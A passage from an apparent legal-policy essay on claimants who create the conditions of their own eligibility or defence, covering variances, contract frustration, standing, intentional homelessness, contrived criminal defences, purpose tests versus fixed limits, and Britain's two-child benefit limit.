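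The argument against granting a variance to a buyer who knew of the restriction is weaker if the land is useless under the existing rules. If a plot is too steep for a house, the original owner did nothing to cause the hardship and might get a variance. If a buyer could not get one, few people would want the land, and it might stay empty. Courts in New Jersey and Pennsylvania have therefore held that buying with knowledge of the restriction does not by itself defeat an application for a variance. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that owners do not automatically lose a claim for compensation by acquiring land after a restriction takes effect.

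Buyers can protect themselves by agreeing to buy only if the town grants a variance, but this does not make the variance easier to get. New York Appellate Digest's *Denial of Variances for Billboards Upheld, Any Hardship Deemed Self-Created* (2017) summarises a case about a trust that owned an undeveloped plot with no road access. The trust had an offer that depended on permission for billboards facing the adjacent highway. The town refused, and the trust lost its appeal.

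### Frustration of contracts

In English contract law, frustration ends a contract automatically if an unforeseen event makes performance impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed. A party cannot rely on frustration if its own choice caused the failure.

The leading case is *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a Canadian appeal to the Privy Council in London. Maritime had hired a trawler, the *St Cuthbert*, from Ocean. The ship fished with an otter trawl, a type of net that required a government licence. Maritime operated five such trawlers and applied for five licences, but the minister granted only three and let Maritime choose which ships would get them. Maritime left out the *St Cuthbert* and argued that the lack of a licence had frustrated the hire contract.

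Maritime lost and had to pay the hire for the ship. Lord Wright held that frustration must not result from a party's own "act or election". The minister had reduced the number of licences, but Maritime had chosen to leave the *St Cuthbert* without one. Its case would have been stronger if it had received no licences, although both companies knew about the licensing rules when they renewed the contract.

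The Court of Appeal extended this reasoning in *The Super Servant Two* (1990). Wijsmuller had agreed to carry a drilling rig from Japan to the waters off Rotterdam on one of two specialised ships, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It planned to use *Super Servant Two*, but that ship sank several months before the voyage. Wijsmuller had promised the other ship to other customers, so it told the rig's owner that it would use neither. The court held that the sinking had not frustrated the contract, even if Wijsmuller was not to blame for it, because Wijsmuller could have used the surviving ship and chose not to. The judges reasoned that frustration ends a contract automatically, so it could not depend on that choice.

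The legal scholar Guenter Treitel criticised this extension. Maritime could have kept its promise to Ocean by leaving one of its own trawlers in port. Wijsmuller could keep its promise to the rig's owner only by breaking a promise to someone else, and any allocation of the remaining ship would have counted as a choice. A carrier with one contract and one ship can therefore rely on frustration if the ship sinks, but a carrier with two contracts and two ships cannot if one sinks.

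Treitel's criticism is convincing, since Wijsmuller did not choose to have too few ships. American law on sales of goods avoids the problem by letting a seller whose supply falls share what is left fairly among its customers. A merchant who lost half his grain in a fire could deliver half of each order. But a voyage cannot usefully be divided, so a court would need some other way to choose between Wijsmuller's customers, such as the dates of their contracts.

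In practice, parties can deal with the risk in the contract. Wijsmuller's contract allowed it to cancel for accidents at sea, and the court held that this clause could protect it if neither the company nor its employees had negligently caused the sinking.

### Relying on one's own breach

In the UK Supreme Court case *King Crude Carriers SA and others v Ridgebury November LLC and others* (2025), the buyers relied on the result of their own breach of contract to avoid paying deposits. They had agreed to buy three ships and to put 10% of the price into accounts held by a third party, but they did not supply the documents needed to open the accounts, so the deposits never fell due. The sellers ended the contracts and claimed the deposits as a debt, arguing that the law should treat a condition as met if a party wrongfully prevents it from being met.

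All five judges rejected the argument. The sellers could claim only damages, which compensate for actual loss, and the court assumed that the ships had become worth more than the agreed price. If a ship was priced at 30 million and its market value had risen to 32 million, the deposit would have been 3 million, but the seller could resell the ship at a profit and would have no loss to claim.

The judges objected that the sellers' principle relied on a fiction and would upset settled rules about sales of goods and land. They also held that there is no general presumption that a contract prevents a party from taking advantage of its own wrong. Some earlier courts had read particular contracts that way, but accepting the sellers' reading would have meant rewriting the contracts in this case.

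The judges thought damages were an adequate remedy and that their decision caused no injustice. This is true if the aim is to compensate the sellers, but a deposit is also meant to discourage the buyer from backing out. A buyer who pays 3 million and then withdraws normally loses it, but one who breaks the contract early enough to prevent payment may lose nothing. Sellers can avoid this result with a clause that makes the deposit payable in any event. Unlike the victim in *Riggs*, they can negotiate in advance what happens if the other side does wrong.

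### Harm suffered in order to sue

To sue in an American federal court, a person must have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications. They could not show that the government had intercepted their own communications, but some had paid to travel abroad to speak to contacts in person instead of by telephone.

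The US Supreme Court decided 5–4 that these costs did not count, because the challengers had chosen to incur them in response to a danger that was too speculative. People "cannot manufacture standing", Justice Samuel Alito wrote, by harming themselves out of fear of something that is not certainly impending. Otherwise anyone with a weak claim to standing could strengthen it by spending money, for example on a plane ticket. But the lawyers had a professional duty to protect their clients' secrets, so they were hardly spending money just to gain standing. Alito acknowledged that the Court had sometimes found standing when people reasonably paid for precautions against a substantial risk. The secrecy of the surveillance made such a risk almost impossible for the challengers to prove.

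In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), groups of doctors who opposed abortion challenged Food and Drug Administration decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. They argued that they had standing because they had diverted resources to research, petitions and public campaigns against those decisions. The Court unanimously held that an organisation cannot gain standing by spending money to gather information and campaign against the defendant's actions, because otherwise almost every pressure group could sue over any policy it disliked.

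However, inviting an injury does not always defeat a claim. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a Black woman asked about flats she did not intend to rent, to test whether the landlord's staff would lie to her about vacancies because of her race. The staff chose to lie, and the Court let her sue even though she had created the opportunity, because Congress had given everyone a right to truthful information about housing.

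### Intentional homelessness

English councils must secure housing for some homeless people, such as families with children. If these people became homeless intentionally, the council has to house them only long enough to give them a reasonable chance of finding somewhere else. Under the Housing Act 1996, people are intentionally homeless if they lost their home because of something they deliberately did or failed to do, and it would have been reasonable for them to stay.

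A person can be "intentionally homeless" without having intended to become homeless. Suppose three tenants can afford their rent but stop paying it and lose their homes. The first spends the money on a holiday without thinking about eviction. The second expects to be evicted but prefers to keep spending. The third wants to be evicted so that the council will provide a better flat. All three caused their homelessness, but only the second and third foresaw it, and only the third intended it. One way to tell those two apart is that only the third tenant's plan would have failed if the landlord had let the tenant stay.

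A council could probably treat all three as intentionally homeless, because each deliberately withheld the rent. If the rule on deprivation of capital applied to homes, it would catch only the third, because it requires that the person acted in order to obtain the benefit. The housing test is therefore easier for officials to apply, but it can deny lasting help to people who were merely foolish.

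Other parts of the test for intentional homelessness make it less strict. People who act in good faith without knowing a relevant fact do not count as acting deliberately. Tenants who could not afford to stay are not intentionally homeless either. In *Samuels v Birmingham City Council* (2019), the UK Supreme Court overturned a decision that a mother of four was intentionally homeless after her housing benefit fell about £150 a month short of her rent. The council had assumed that she could make up the difference from her other benefits, without properly considering what the family needed to live on.

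The applicant's conduct must also remain the cause of the homelessness. In *Haile v Waltham Forest* (2015), a woman gave up her room in a hostel for single people and had a baby a few months later. She would have had to leave anyway once the baby was born. The UK Supreme Court held that her earlier choice was no longer the cause of her homelessness when the council decided her case.

### Causing the conditions of a criminal defence

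Criminal lawyers have done the most detailed work on the difference between causing, foreseeing and intending a need, because that difference can decide whether someone is guilty of murder. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, imagines a camper whose faulty exhaust starts a forest fire. The fire threatens a town, and the camper saves it by burning a farmer's field as a firebreak. Normally, the law allows a person to destroy property to prevent a greater harm. But under a Colorado statute in force at the time, people lost this defence if their own conduct had contributed to the emergency, apparently even when they were not at fault.

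Other statutes required fault but did not specify what the fault had to relate to. The camper might have been careless about the exhaust with no reason to expect that a field would need to burn. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have partly adopted, limits the defence for people who carelessly create an emergency but does not mention those who do so on purpose. Read literally, it could treat a deliberate fire-starter better than a careless one.

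Robinson proposes keeping the defence for the later act and punishing the earlier one. Everyone should want the camper to burn the field once the town is in danger. If the law denied him the defence, he would have a reason to let the town burn, and the farmer could lawfully stop him from saving it. A neighbour who helped him would act lawfully, while the camper would commit a crime by doing the same thing.

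The camper's punishment would depend on his state of mind about the field when he started the forest fire.

| When he started the forest fire, the camper | Offence he could be guilty of for the field |
|---|---|
| wanted an excuse to burn the field | Intentional destruction |
| knew that someone might have to burn it | Reckless destruction |
| should have known this but did not | Negligent destruction, where that is a crime |
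| had no reason to expect it | None |

He could also be guilty of a separate offence for the forest fire itself. The table separates carelessness about an exhaust from a plan to destroy a farm, while a simple ban on self-created defences would treat them alike.

Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, similarly argues that there is no theoretical puzzle once a court judges the person's culpability separately at each moment. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that most criminal theorists favour this approach, but that the law mostly bars the defence on the ground that the person who contrived it has unclean hands.

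One difficulty is that some crimes require a particular act. *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* (Finkelstein and Katz, 2008) gives the example of a man who has himself hypnotised so that he will commit a burglary. He is responsible for his actions when he visits the hypnotist, but no longer responsible when he enters the building, which is the act that burglary requires. The philosopher Michael Moore would reply that the man enters the building by causing himself to enter it. This seems right for a planned burglary, but it stretches the wording of criminal statutes, which courts are supposed to read strictly.

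Robinson also admits that his approach may be too complicated for a jury. Jurors would have to decide what someone thought about a crime before it happened. He cites a study in which individual jurors understood only about 53% of their instructions.

### Why some contrived claims succeed

Leo Katz, an American law professor, is more sceptical that the law can stop people from creating their own defences. In *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, Katz and Sandroni (2022) argue that every reasonable legal system is open to such manoeuvres, even if nobody lies or breaks the law.

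They describe the law as a rule that picks out the legal options from those a person has. In their example, someone facing a deadly attack can kill the attacker, escape, or be killed. Killing is illegal as long as escape is possible, but becomes legal if the only options left are killing and being killed. A person who wants to kill can therefore make it legal by blocking the escape route first. Where people have no duty to retreat, they don't need to block it.

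A theorem by the economist Amartya Sen implies that a law can prevent people from gaining by adding or removing options only if it ranks every possible act on a single scale and always permits only the best available act, or acts if several tie. The law of duress shows why such a rule would be unacceptable, for example when criminals order a writer to help rob a bank.

- If they threaten her with severe physical pain, the law lets her either help them or endure the pain.
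- If they threaten only to destroy her manuscript, she must refuse and lose it.
- If she has to choose between the pain and losing the manuscript, she may choose either, because the choice affects only her.

On a single scale, the first and third cases would make the pain equal to both the robbery and the loss of the manuscript. The robbery and the loss would then be equal, but in the second case the law permits only the loss. To make the law consistent in this sense, legislators would have to let people rob banks to save manuscripts, make them endure severe pain instead of helping, or stop them from choosing between two harms to themselves.

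This explains why contrived claims can succeed even when lawmakers have made no mistake. The law responds to the choices people actually have, and people can sometimes change those choices in advance. But the theorem does not show that any particular manoeuvre should succeed. A legislature could ban killing by anyone who had deliberately blocked their own escape. Katz and Sandroni accept that such rules can reduce manipulation, but they argue that no single goal the law tries to maximise can justify the harm they do. This ban, for example, would require someone under deadly attack to let themselves be killed.

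### Provoking an attack in order to kill

Robinson's best test case is a man who wants to kill a violent acquaintance. The man writes to him, falsely claiming to have the acquaintance's stolen watch. As the man hoped, the acquaintance attacks him, and the man kills him in self-defence.

The Model Penal Code does not let someone use deadly force if he provoked the attack in the same encounter, intending to cause death or serious injury. This rule might not cover the case, because the man sent the letter before the encounter. Robinson would let him defend himself but convict him of murder, or at least attempted murder, for sending the letter with intent to kill. If he had wanted only a fist fight but knew that it might turn deadly, he would be guilty of reckless homicide. If he had honestly believed that he had the watch and had no reason to expect violence, he would not be guilty of any crime.

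On Katz's theory, the scheme might work because the law lets people defend themselves against an unlawful attack, and the letter does not make the attack lawful. Katz's earlier paper, *Targeted Killings and the Strategic Use of Self-Defense* (2012), goes further and suggests that using self-defence strategically is not illegitimate. One argument for this view is that the acquaintance, unlike a forest fire, had a choice and could have ignored the letter or called the police.

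Robinson's answer is better in this case. The acquaintance's wrong gives the man a reason to defend himself but does not excuse a plan to bring about the acquaintance's death. Punishing the man for the letter also avoids the problem Katz and Sandroni identify, because he may still save his life when he is attacked.

The case for punishment is weaker if the provocation is lawful. Robinson would also convict someone who walks into a public meeting of political enemies, hoping that they will attack and give him an excuse to injure them. The false letter is good evidence of a scheme, but people attend hostile meetings for many reasons, including to protest or listen. Unless the person had told someone about the plan, a jury would have to infer it largely from his political views and his presence at the meeting. A prosecutor could then use the rule against people who expected trouble but did not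 want it.

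## Testing for purpose or drawing a fixed line

A jury deciding why someone attended a public meeting faces much the same problem as an official deciding why a pensioner gave away a house. Legislators can avoid the problem by basing the outcome on a date or an amount, but such a rule also catches honest people and misses schemers who plan around it. The following table compares how the doctrines handle purpose, time and proof.

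| Doctrine | What defeats the claim | Whose purpose counts | Time window | Who must prove it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British means-tested benefits | Parting with capital to get the benefit | Claimant's | None, but notional capital shrinks | Claimant that the money has gone, officials on purpose | Officials count the money as the claimant's |
| US Medicaid | Transfer below fair value | Applicant's, only as an excuse | 60 months | Applicant must rebut a presumption | Months without cover |
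| Australian age pension | Gifts above a set amount | Nobody's | Five years | No purpose to prove | Excess counts as an asset |
| Slayer rule | A sufficiently wrongful killing | Nobody's, though intent to kill may matter | None | Whoever opposes the killer | Killer does not inherit |
| English illegality defence | Allowing the claim would harm the legal system's integrity | Nobody's in particular | None | Usually the defendant | Claim fails |
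| US economic substance | No real change in position, or no substantial non-tax purpose | Taxpayer's | None | Usually the taxpayer | Tax due, plus a penalty |
| British general anti-abuse rule | Tax advantage as a main purpose, and abusive arrangements | Inferred from the arrangements | None of its own | HMRC | Tax adjusted, plus a penalty |
| Treaty principal purpose test | Treaty benefit as a principal purpose | Inferred from all the facts | None | Tax authority, then taxpayer on the exception | Benefit refused |
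| British VAT on split businesses | Artificial separation | Nobody's since 1997 | From the direction onwards | HMRC | Businesses count as one |
| EU farm aid | Artificial conditions, contrary to the scheme's aims | Applicant's | None | Paying agency | Payment refused |
| English veil piercing | Company used to evade an existing duty | Controller's | Duty must come first | Whoever asks the court | Company disregarded for that duty |
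| New York use variance | Self-created hardship | Nobody's | None | Owner must show the hardship was not self-created | Variance refused |
| English homelessness rule | Deliberate act that cost the person a home | Nobody's | Until another cause takes over | Council | Short-term housing only |

Several of these tests do not depend on why people acted, but only the Australian rule relies entirely on a fixed line. HMRC no longer has to prove why a couple divided their café business, but it must still judge whether the division is artificial, so removing purpose from a test does not always make it easy to apply.

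### How strong the purpose must be

Most purpose tests differ in how important the forbidden purpose must have been. A sole-purpose test is the hardest for officials to satisfy. In the EU farm cases, for example, the applicant must have created the conditions "exclusively" for an improper advantage. Australia's general tax rule requires a dominant purpose. Under the treaty test and the British tax rule, the forbidden purpose need only be one of the principal or main purposes, and under the British benefits rule it need only be a significant one. Medicaid is stricter still towards applicants, who lose if qualifying was any part of their reason.

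In *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, Verstein (2018) compares such standards across many areas of American law. He calculates that lawmakers could define more than a thousand, but finds that courts commonly use only four: sole, primary, but-for and any. Under the but-for standard, the forbidden motive counts only if the person would have acted differently without it. To show where the standards diverge, Verstein gives each motive a strength, where 1 is just enough to make someone act for that reason alone. He does not mean the numbers as psychology.

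Suppose three people each give a house to a daughter, partly to help her and partly to qualify for a benefit. Here, a purpose counts as "significant" if its strength is greater than 0.5.

| Giver | Wish to help | Wish to qualify | Sole | Primary | But-for | Significant | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 0.8 | 0.6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| David | 1.1 | 1.3 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
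| Emma | 1.5 | 0.3 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Carol mainly wanted to help her daughter but would have kept the house if there were no benefit to gain. David cared more about the benefit but would have given the house away even without it. The primary standard applies only to David and the but-for standard applies only to Carol, so neither is stricter in every case.

The choice of standard can decide a case. According to Verstein, a boss who fires a worker partly for absenteeism and partly out of prejudice loses if the prejudice was about race, but can win if it was about age. In *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (2018), he reports that courts increasingly use the but-for standard for mixed motives. In the earlier article, he complains that judges often adopt a standard just because they find a single alternative unworkable.

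British advisers have questioned the choice too. In *Housing Benefit and Deprivation of Capital*, a 2012 discussion on the rightsnet forum, one contributor argued that officials should have to prove a dominant purpose. The housing benefit regulation referred to "the purpose" of getting benefit rather than a significant purpose, and case law already required a dominant purpose under a neighbouring rule about contrived claims. The argument from the wording is reasonable, but parents who give a house to their children usually do so mainly to benefit them. A dominant purpose test would therefore allow most gifts within families, including many that the parents timed to suit a claim.

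How strong the motive must be is a separate question from who has to prove it. In *Gross v. FBL Fin. Servs*, a 2009 age discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the ordinary rule that the person bringing a claim bears the burden of proof unless the statute assigns it otherwise. A legislature can make a lenient purpose standard severe by reversing that burden, because people who had good reasons but cannot prove them then lose along with those who had bad ones.

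### Actual thoughts and inferred purposes

Some tests, such as the British benefits test, depend on what a particular person had in mind, while others, such as the Australian tax test, depend on the purpose a reasonable observer would infer from what the person did. Both usually rely on the same evidence, such as timing and the sums involved. They can lead to different results when someone acts oddly for an honest reason, as when a claimant wastes an inheritance without thinking about benefits.

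Officials can easily slip from one kind of test into the other. An adviser on the rightsnet thread described an elderly man who had spent about £30,000 in two years, much of it helping his family and taking them on holiday. The council refused him housing benefit because he "should have spent his capital on paying his rent", so it judged whether his spending was sensible rather than what his purpose was. Garden Court Chambers cites a decision that a tribunal was wrong to expect a claimant to spend a whole inheritance on living expenses that benefits had previously covered. The elderly man also had memory problems and struggled to say where the money went. Because claimants must account for money they recently had, he could lose for lack of records even if he had never thought about benefits.

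A test of inferred purpose spares officials from deciding whether someone is telling the truth, and its results are easier to predict. It is less suitable for people whose behaviour is hard to interpret, such as those who are ill or badly advised. It is fairer to judge companies with lawyers and accountants by how their transactions appear.

### Kaplow on rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of fixed laws, or rules, and open-ended ones, or standards. He distinguishes them by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before people act, while much of a standard's content is decided afterwards, when a court or official applies it. For example, a legislature could list the chemicals that factories must not release, or it could ban the release of "hazardous" chemicals and let courts decide later which those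 are. Similarly, a 60-month look-back period is a rule, whereas "a significant purpose" is largely a standard.

Rules cost more to make, because someone must study the question in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people must predict what a court will say and the court must then investigate. Let F be the extra cost of making a rule, s the saving each time someone uses it instead of a standard, and n the number of uses. On cost alone, the rule is worthwhile if

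n × s > F.

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, recommends rules for common activities, such as the disposal of dry-cleaning fluid, and standards for situations that rarely recur. If a rule costs 600,000 more to prepare than a standard and saves 300 per use, it pays for itself after 2,000 uses. Kaplow counts every use by people who consult the law, whether or not they end up in court. For example, a rule about family gifts might produce 50 disputes a year but guide 10,000 families who never have one.

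Kaplow separates when the law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Rules can draw finer distinctions than standards, although people often assume the opposite. A tax code can distinguish hundreds of situations, while a busy tribunal applying a standard may consider only two or three facts. Standards also become more like rules as judges decide cases. A newcomer would learn little from the phrase "significant operative purpose", but decades of decisions about debts, gifts and carpets have made the test easier to apply. Kaplow asks why lawmakers should wait for such decisions, leaving everyone uncertain in the meantime, when they could often study the question at the start.

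His analysis mostly concerns laws that control harmful conduct, such as pollution, and he warns that it applies differently to eligibility for benefits. Advance guidance may matter less there because officials decide a claim before they pay it. But people give money away years before they claim, and they need to know the consequences when they give. His more important caveat here is that greater detail in advance may help people who want to evade a law, so some uncertainty may be useful. This matters for benefits because the families who learn a rule most thoroughly may be the ones who intend to get around it.

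### The cost of mistakes

A test that takes little work to apply can still be a bad one if it leads to too many wrong decisions. Suppose 1,000 companies created in a year meet the conditions for a tax relief. Of these, 100 are abusive, because their owners created them only to multiply the relief, and 900 are legitimate. Officials could examine each owner's purpose, or refuse the relief to every company whose owner had set up another in the previous twelve months.

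| Test | Abusive companies caught | Abusive companies missed | Honest companies wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | 70 | 30 | 45 |
| Fixed limit | 95 | 5 | 270 |

Let each wrongful refusal cost 3 and each missed abuse cost m. The total costs are

purpose test: 30 × m + 45 × 3 = 30m + 135

fixed limit: 5 × m + 270 × 3 = 5m + 810.

The fixed limit is better when 5m + 810 is less than 30m + 135, which is when m is more than 27. The limit catches 25 more abusive companies but wrongly refuses 225 more honest ones, or nine for each extra abusive company caught. It is therefore better only if missing an abusive company is more than nine times as bad as refusing an honest one.

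The result depends heavily on how common abuse is. If only 20 of the 1,000 companies were abusive and each test kept its error rates, the purpose test would miss 6 and wrongly refuse 49, while the limit would miss 1 and wrongly refuse 294. The limit would then be the better choice only if a missed abuse cost more than 147, up from 27. Legislators who react to a few notorious cases with a fixed limit may therefore do more harm than good.

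Kaplow's costs have the opposite effect. If examining purpose costs an extra 0.3 per company, the original purpose test costs 300 more in total, and the break-even point falls from 27 to 15.

### How people game each test

These calculations assume that people do not respond to the test, but planners do. Under the fixed limit, an owner can wait twelve months and a day before setting up the next company, or ask a cousin to register it. If these workarounds meant that the limit caught only 60 of the 100 abusive companies, it would catch fewer than the purpose test and still wrongly refuse 270 honest ones. It would then be the worse test, however much harm each missed abuse did.

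A purpose test gives people a reason to prepare explanations, such as the board papers and family notes that advisers recommend. If this cut the number of abusive companies the purpose test caught from 70 to 40, while the fixed limit still caught 95, the limit would be better whenever a missed abuse cost more than about 12.

A schemer's best defence depends on which purpose test applies. Belton's *Mixed-motive Cases in Employment Discrimination Law Revisited* distinguishes a pretext case, where the dispute is whether a lawful or an unlawful reason explains the decision, from a mixed-motive case, where both played a part. Under a sole purpose test, the schemer needs only one genuine additional reason, which is often easy to find. An owner might open a separate bank account for each company and say, perhaps truthfully, that this simplifies the bookkeeping. Under a "significant" purpose test,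 adding a reason does not help, because the forbidden purpose remains. The schemer must hide that purpose, which is riskier when employees and advisers know about the plan.

Under a but-for test, owners would instead try to show that they would have created the companies anyway. A false claim would be hard to support if similar owners who could not get the relief almost never create ten companies. Courts could make more use of such comparisons, because planners cannot easily change what other people did.

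### The purpose of an organisation

An organisation may have no single purpose. Suppose a nine-member board votes unanimously to set up a subsidiary. Three directors want the tax relief, three want to limit the firm's liability, and three want to satisfy a bank. If five votes are enough, the board would have approved the subsidiary without the three who wanted the relief, so the relief was not a but-for motive. If the firm's rules require seven votes, the relief was a but-for motive, and so were the other two reasons, even though the directors' thoughts are the same in both cases.

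Verstein points out that when three motives are equally strong, none is primary, so the result of a primary motive test depends on whether a court groups some of them together. If four directors had wanted the relief, three the limited liability and two the bank's approval, the relief would have been the most common reason, but most of the board would still have had a commercial one. A rule that refers to "one of the principal purposes" does not require the court to choose between motives.

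The person with the forbidden purpose may not have a vote. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable for a dismissal even though the biased supervisors had not made the decision, if a supervisor acted out of bias, intended the dismissal and was a proximate cause of it. By analogy, if a finance manager recommends creating ten subsidiaries to multiply a relief but gives the board other reasons, a court could treat the manager's purpose as the company's. Otherwise, organisations could protect themselves by keeping their directors ignorant.

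Australia's tax rule reaches a similar result because the dominant purpose of one participant in the scheme is enough. The British benefits rule would work poorly for organisations because it depends on what one claimant knew and intended. When the case involves a company, a court can usually decide more reliably by looking at what the arrangement did and whether anyone would have paid for it without the relief.

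Verstein thinks judges exaggerate the difficulty of mixed motives, because they need to resolve only what their standard requires. He is right that a court applying a primary motive test need not measure every motive precisely, but this does not help the court decide whose motives to include.

### Combining purpose and fixed limits

One way to combine the tests is a rebuttable presumption. Anyone who crosses a fixed line loses unless they can prove an acceptable purpose, as with Medicaid transfers. In the company example, suppose that setting up another company within twelve months only creates a presumption of abuse. Of the 95 abusive companies over the line, 85 fail to rebut it, and so do 54 of the 270 honest ones. The test misses 15 abuses and wrongly refuses 54 companies, at a cost of

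15m + 162.

The presumption is cheaper than the purpose test if m is more than 1.8, and cheaper than the fixed limit if m is less than 64.8. But this advantage depends on honest people being able to prove their reasons. If half of the 270 failed because of poor records, the presumption would be the cheapest of the three only when m was between 18 and 40.5. Presumptions are therefore better suited to businesses that keep accounts than to elderly people who gave money to their families.

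Under a safe harbour, such as India's exemption for small tax benefits, officials look into purpose only when a case exceeds a fixed limit. Safe harbours are most useful where small cases are common and do little harm. The limit must apply to the combined total of everything one person controls, so that people can't avoid it by splitting a large case into small ones.

Legislators can also combine a fixed line with a purpose test for people who deliberately stay just outside it. For example, a statute could refuse relief to a second company set up within twelve months, and to a later one if the owner delayed it mainly to escape the limit. This would catch an owner who waits a year and a day for that reason, but owners who waited for ordinary reasons would lose some of the certainty that the line was meant to provide.

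A compromise is to reserve the backstop for flagrant cases and require officials to prove that a case is flagrant. Britain's general anti-abuse rule does this for tax through its double reasonableness test. Kaplow notes that a more complex law can even reduce total costs if it discourages people from paying advisers to design elaborate schemes.

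## When the claimant is innocent of the scheme

An owner who loses a tax relief under one of these tests at least chose to set up the extra company. With benefits for children, a parent makes the choice, but the child may go without if the state refuses to pay. The child is as innocent as the killer's children in Maryland who could not inherit from their grandfather.

The state faces a dilemma if the claimant has a real need that it cannot meet without also giving the creator a profit. Paying the claimant rewards the creator, while refusing harms someone who had no part in the scheme. Let t be the part of the payment that reaches the creator and k what the creator spends on the claimant, so that the creator's profit is t − k. For the hypothetical firm with a thousand minds, the profit is 100 − 20 = 80 a month for each mind.

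For most parents, t − k is negative. A mother who receives £3,500 a year for a child and spends £6,000 on the child is £2,500 worse off. Legislators in Britain and the United States have nevertheless limited what families receive for additional children, partly because they thought the payments encouraged people on low incomes to have more children.

### Britain's two-child limit

Universal credit includes a monthly amount for each child, called the child element, which was £292.81 for most children in 2025–26. Between April 2017 and April 2026, a household could generally receive it for only two children. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), officials paid for the two oldest children and any others born before 6 April 2017. At the 2025–26 rate, a family whose third child was born on or after that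 date missed out on about £3,500 a year. Contact (2026), a charity for families with disabled children, says the limit never applied to child benefit, a separate payment, or to the extra element for a disabled child.

Most of the exceptions covered children whom the parents had not simply chosen to add to the family. A family with one child that then had twins received the child element for all three. Officials also paid for a child conceived through rape or in a coercive relationship, and for a child who would have entered care if relatives or friends had not taken them in. Adopters choose to have another child, but an exception also covered them if the child would otherwise have been in care, where the state would have had to pay anyway.

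The rape exception applied only to a third or later child. A woman whose first child was conceived through rape, and who later chose to have two more, received the child element for only two of the three. There was also no exception for parents who had three children when they could afford them and then lost a job or a partner.

Two mothers and eight of their children challenged the limit under the European Convention on Human Rights. One mother's youngest child was born on 19 April 2017, thirteen days after the cut-off. In *R (on the application of SC, CB and 8 children)* (2021), all seven judges of the UK Supreme Court rejected the challenge. Lord Reed held that the government had not intended the limit to affect women's decisions about having children. The official record is less clear, because a 2015 government assessment suggested that people "may have fewer children" in response. Ministers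 later told a parliamentary committee, however, that the policy did not attempt to limit family size.

The children argued that the limit discriminated against them, because adults who received benefits such as jobseeker's allowance faced no equivalent. Lord Reed rejected the comparison because the parents, not the children, were entitled to the tax credit, which was paid as a lump sum. But he accepted that the limit treated children in large families differently from children in small ones, so the government had to justify the difference.

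Lord Reed found two legitimate aims: saving public money, and keeping the system fair by limiting how far claimants are guaranteed more income when they have another child. Judges generally accept Parliament's choices about welfare spending unless they are manifestly unreasonable, and Parliament had considered the harm to children before deciding that its reasons outweighed that harm. Lord Reed thought legal reasoning could not settle whether this was the right choice, so the ruling establishes that Parliament was free to put the payers first but is little help in deciding whether it should have.

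### What the limit did to births and child poverty

Births were already falling in Britain when the limit began, so a simple comparison of birth rates before and after 2017 would mislead. Reader, Portes and Patrick (2022), in *Does Cutting Child Benefits Reduce Fertility in Larger Families?*, used a method known as triple differences. They took about 3.4 million births in England and Wales from 2015 to 2019, combined them with survey data on how many women there were in each group, and estimated the yearly chance that a woman would have a child. They then calculated

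effect = (A − B) − (C − D),

where each letter is the change in that chance after April 2017. A is the change for women in low-income occupations who already had at least two children, and B is the change for women in better-paid occupations with as many children. C and D are the corresponding changes for women with one child or none, whom the limit did not affect.

Suppose the chance fell by 0.8 percentage points for low-income women with large families (group A) and by 0.3 for group B, a difference of 0.5 points. Suppose it also fell by 0.3 points for low-income women with small families (group C) and by 0.2 for group D, a difference of 0.1 points. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves only 0.4 points that can be attributed to the limit.

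The researchers' preferred estimate was a fall of 0.36 percentage points, or about 5%. With about 1.6 million women in group A, according to their survey data, that would mean roughly 5,800 fewer births a year. A French study of child payments would have implied a fall of more than seven points from a cut this large. The researchers' data end in 2019, so they could not measure any larger response that developed later as more parents learned about the limit. The revised version, *Does cutting child benefits reduce fertility in larger families?* (Reader, Portes and Patrick, 2025), added a second method, a regression discontinuity design, which compares births on either side of a cut-off. It concluded that there had been "little to no decline".

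Most of the burden therefore fell on children who were born anyway. If a limit prevents a share e of the births it applies to, the number of children who go without for each birth prevented is

(1 − e) ÷ e.

If e is 5%, 19 children would go without for each birth prevented. The true share may be higher among women who stood to lose money, because some women in low-income occupations were not on benefits. But even at 10%, nine children would go without for each birth prevented.

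The Department for Work and Pensions' *Removing the two-child limit on Universal Credit* (2025) estimates how many children the limit put into relative poverty, which in Britain usually means living on less than 60% of the median household income. Measured after housing costs, the figure was about 300,000 in 2025–26 and would have reached 450,000 by 2029–30. Analysts simulated household incomes with and without the limit, assuming that nobody would change their behaviour. The estimates therefore overstate the harm if the limit pushed some parents to work longer hours, and understate what abolition will achieve if a larger payment leads more eligible families to claim.

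Child poverty was also the government's main reason for ending the limit. It announced the decision in November 2025. The Act became law on 18 March 2026, according to the government press release *Two child limit scrapped* (2026). The child element is now payable for every child in monthly assessment periods that began on or after 6 April 2026. The change will cost an estimated £3.0 billion in 2029–30.

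Some families gained nothing when the two-child limit ended. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit claimants statistics on the two child limit policy, April 2026* (2026) counted 478,120 households that were missing the child element for at least one child at that point. Officials expected payments to rise for 436,780 of them. Most of the others had already reached the separate benefit cap, which still limits the total a household can receive.

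### American family caps

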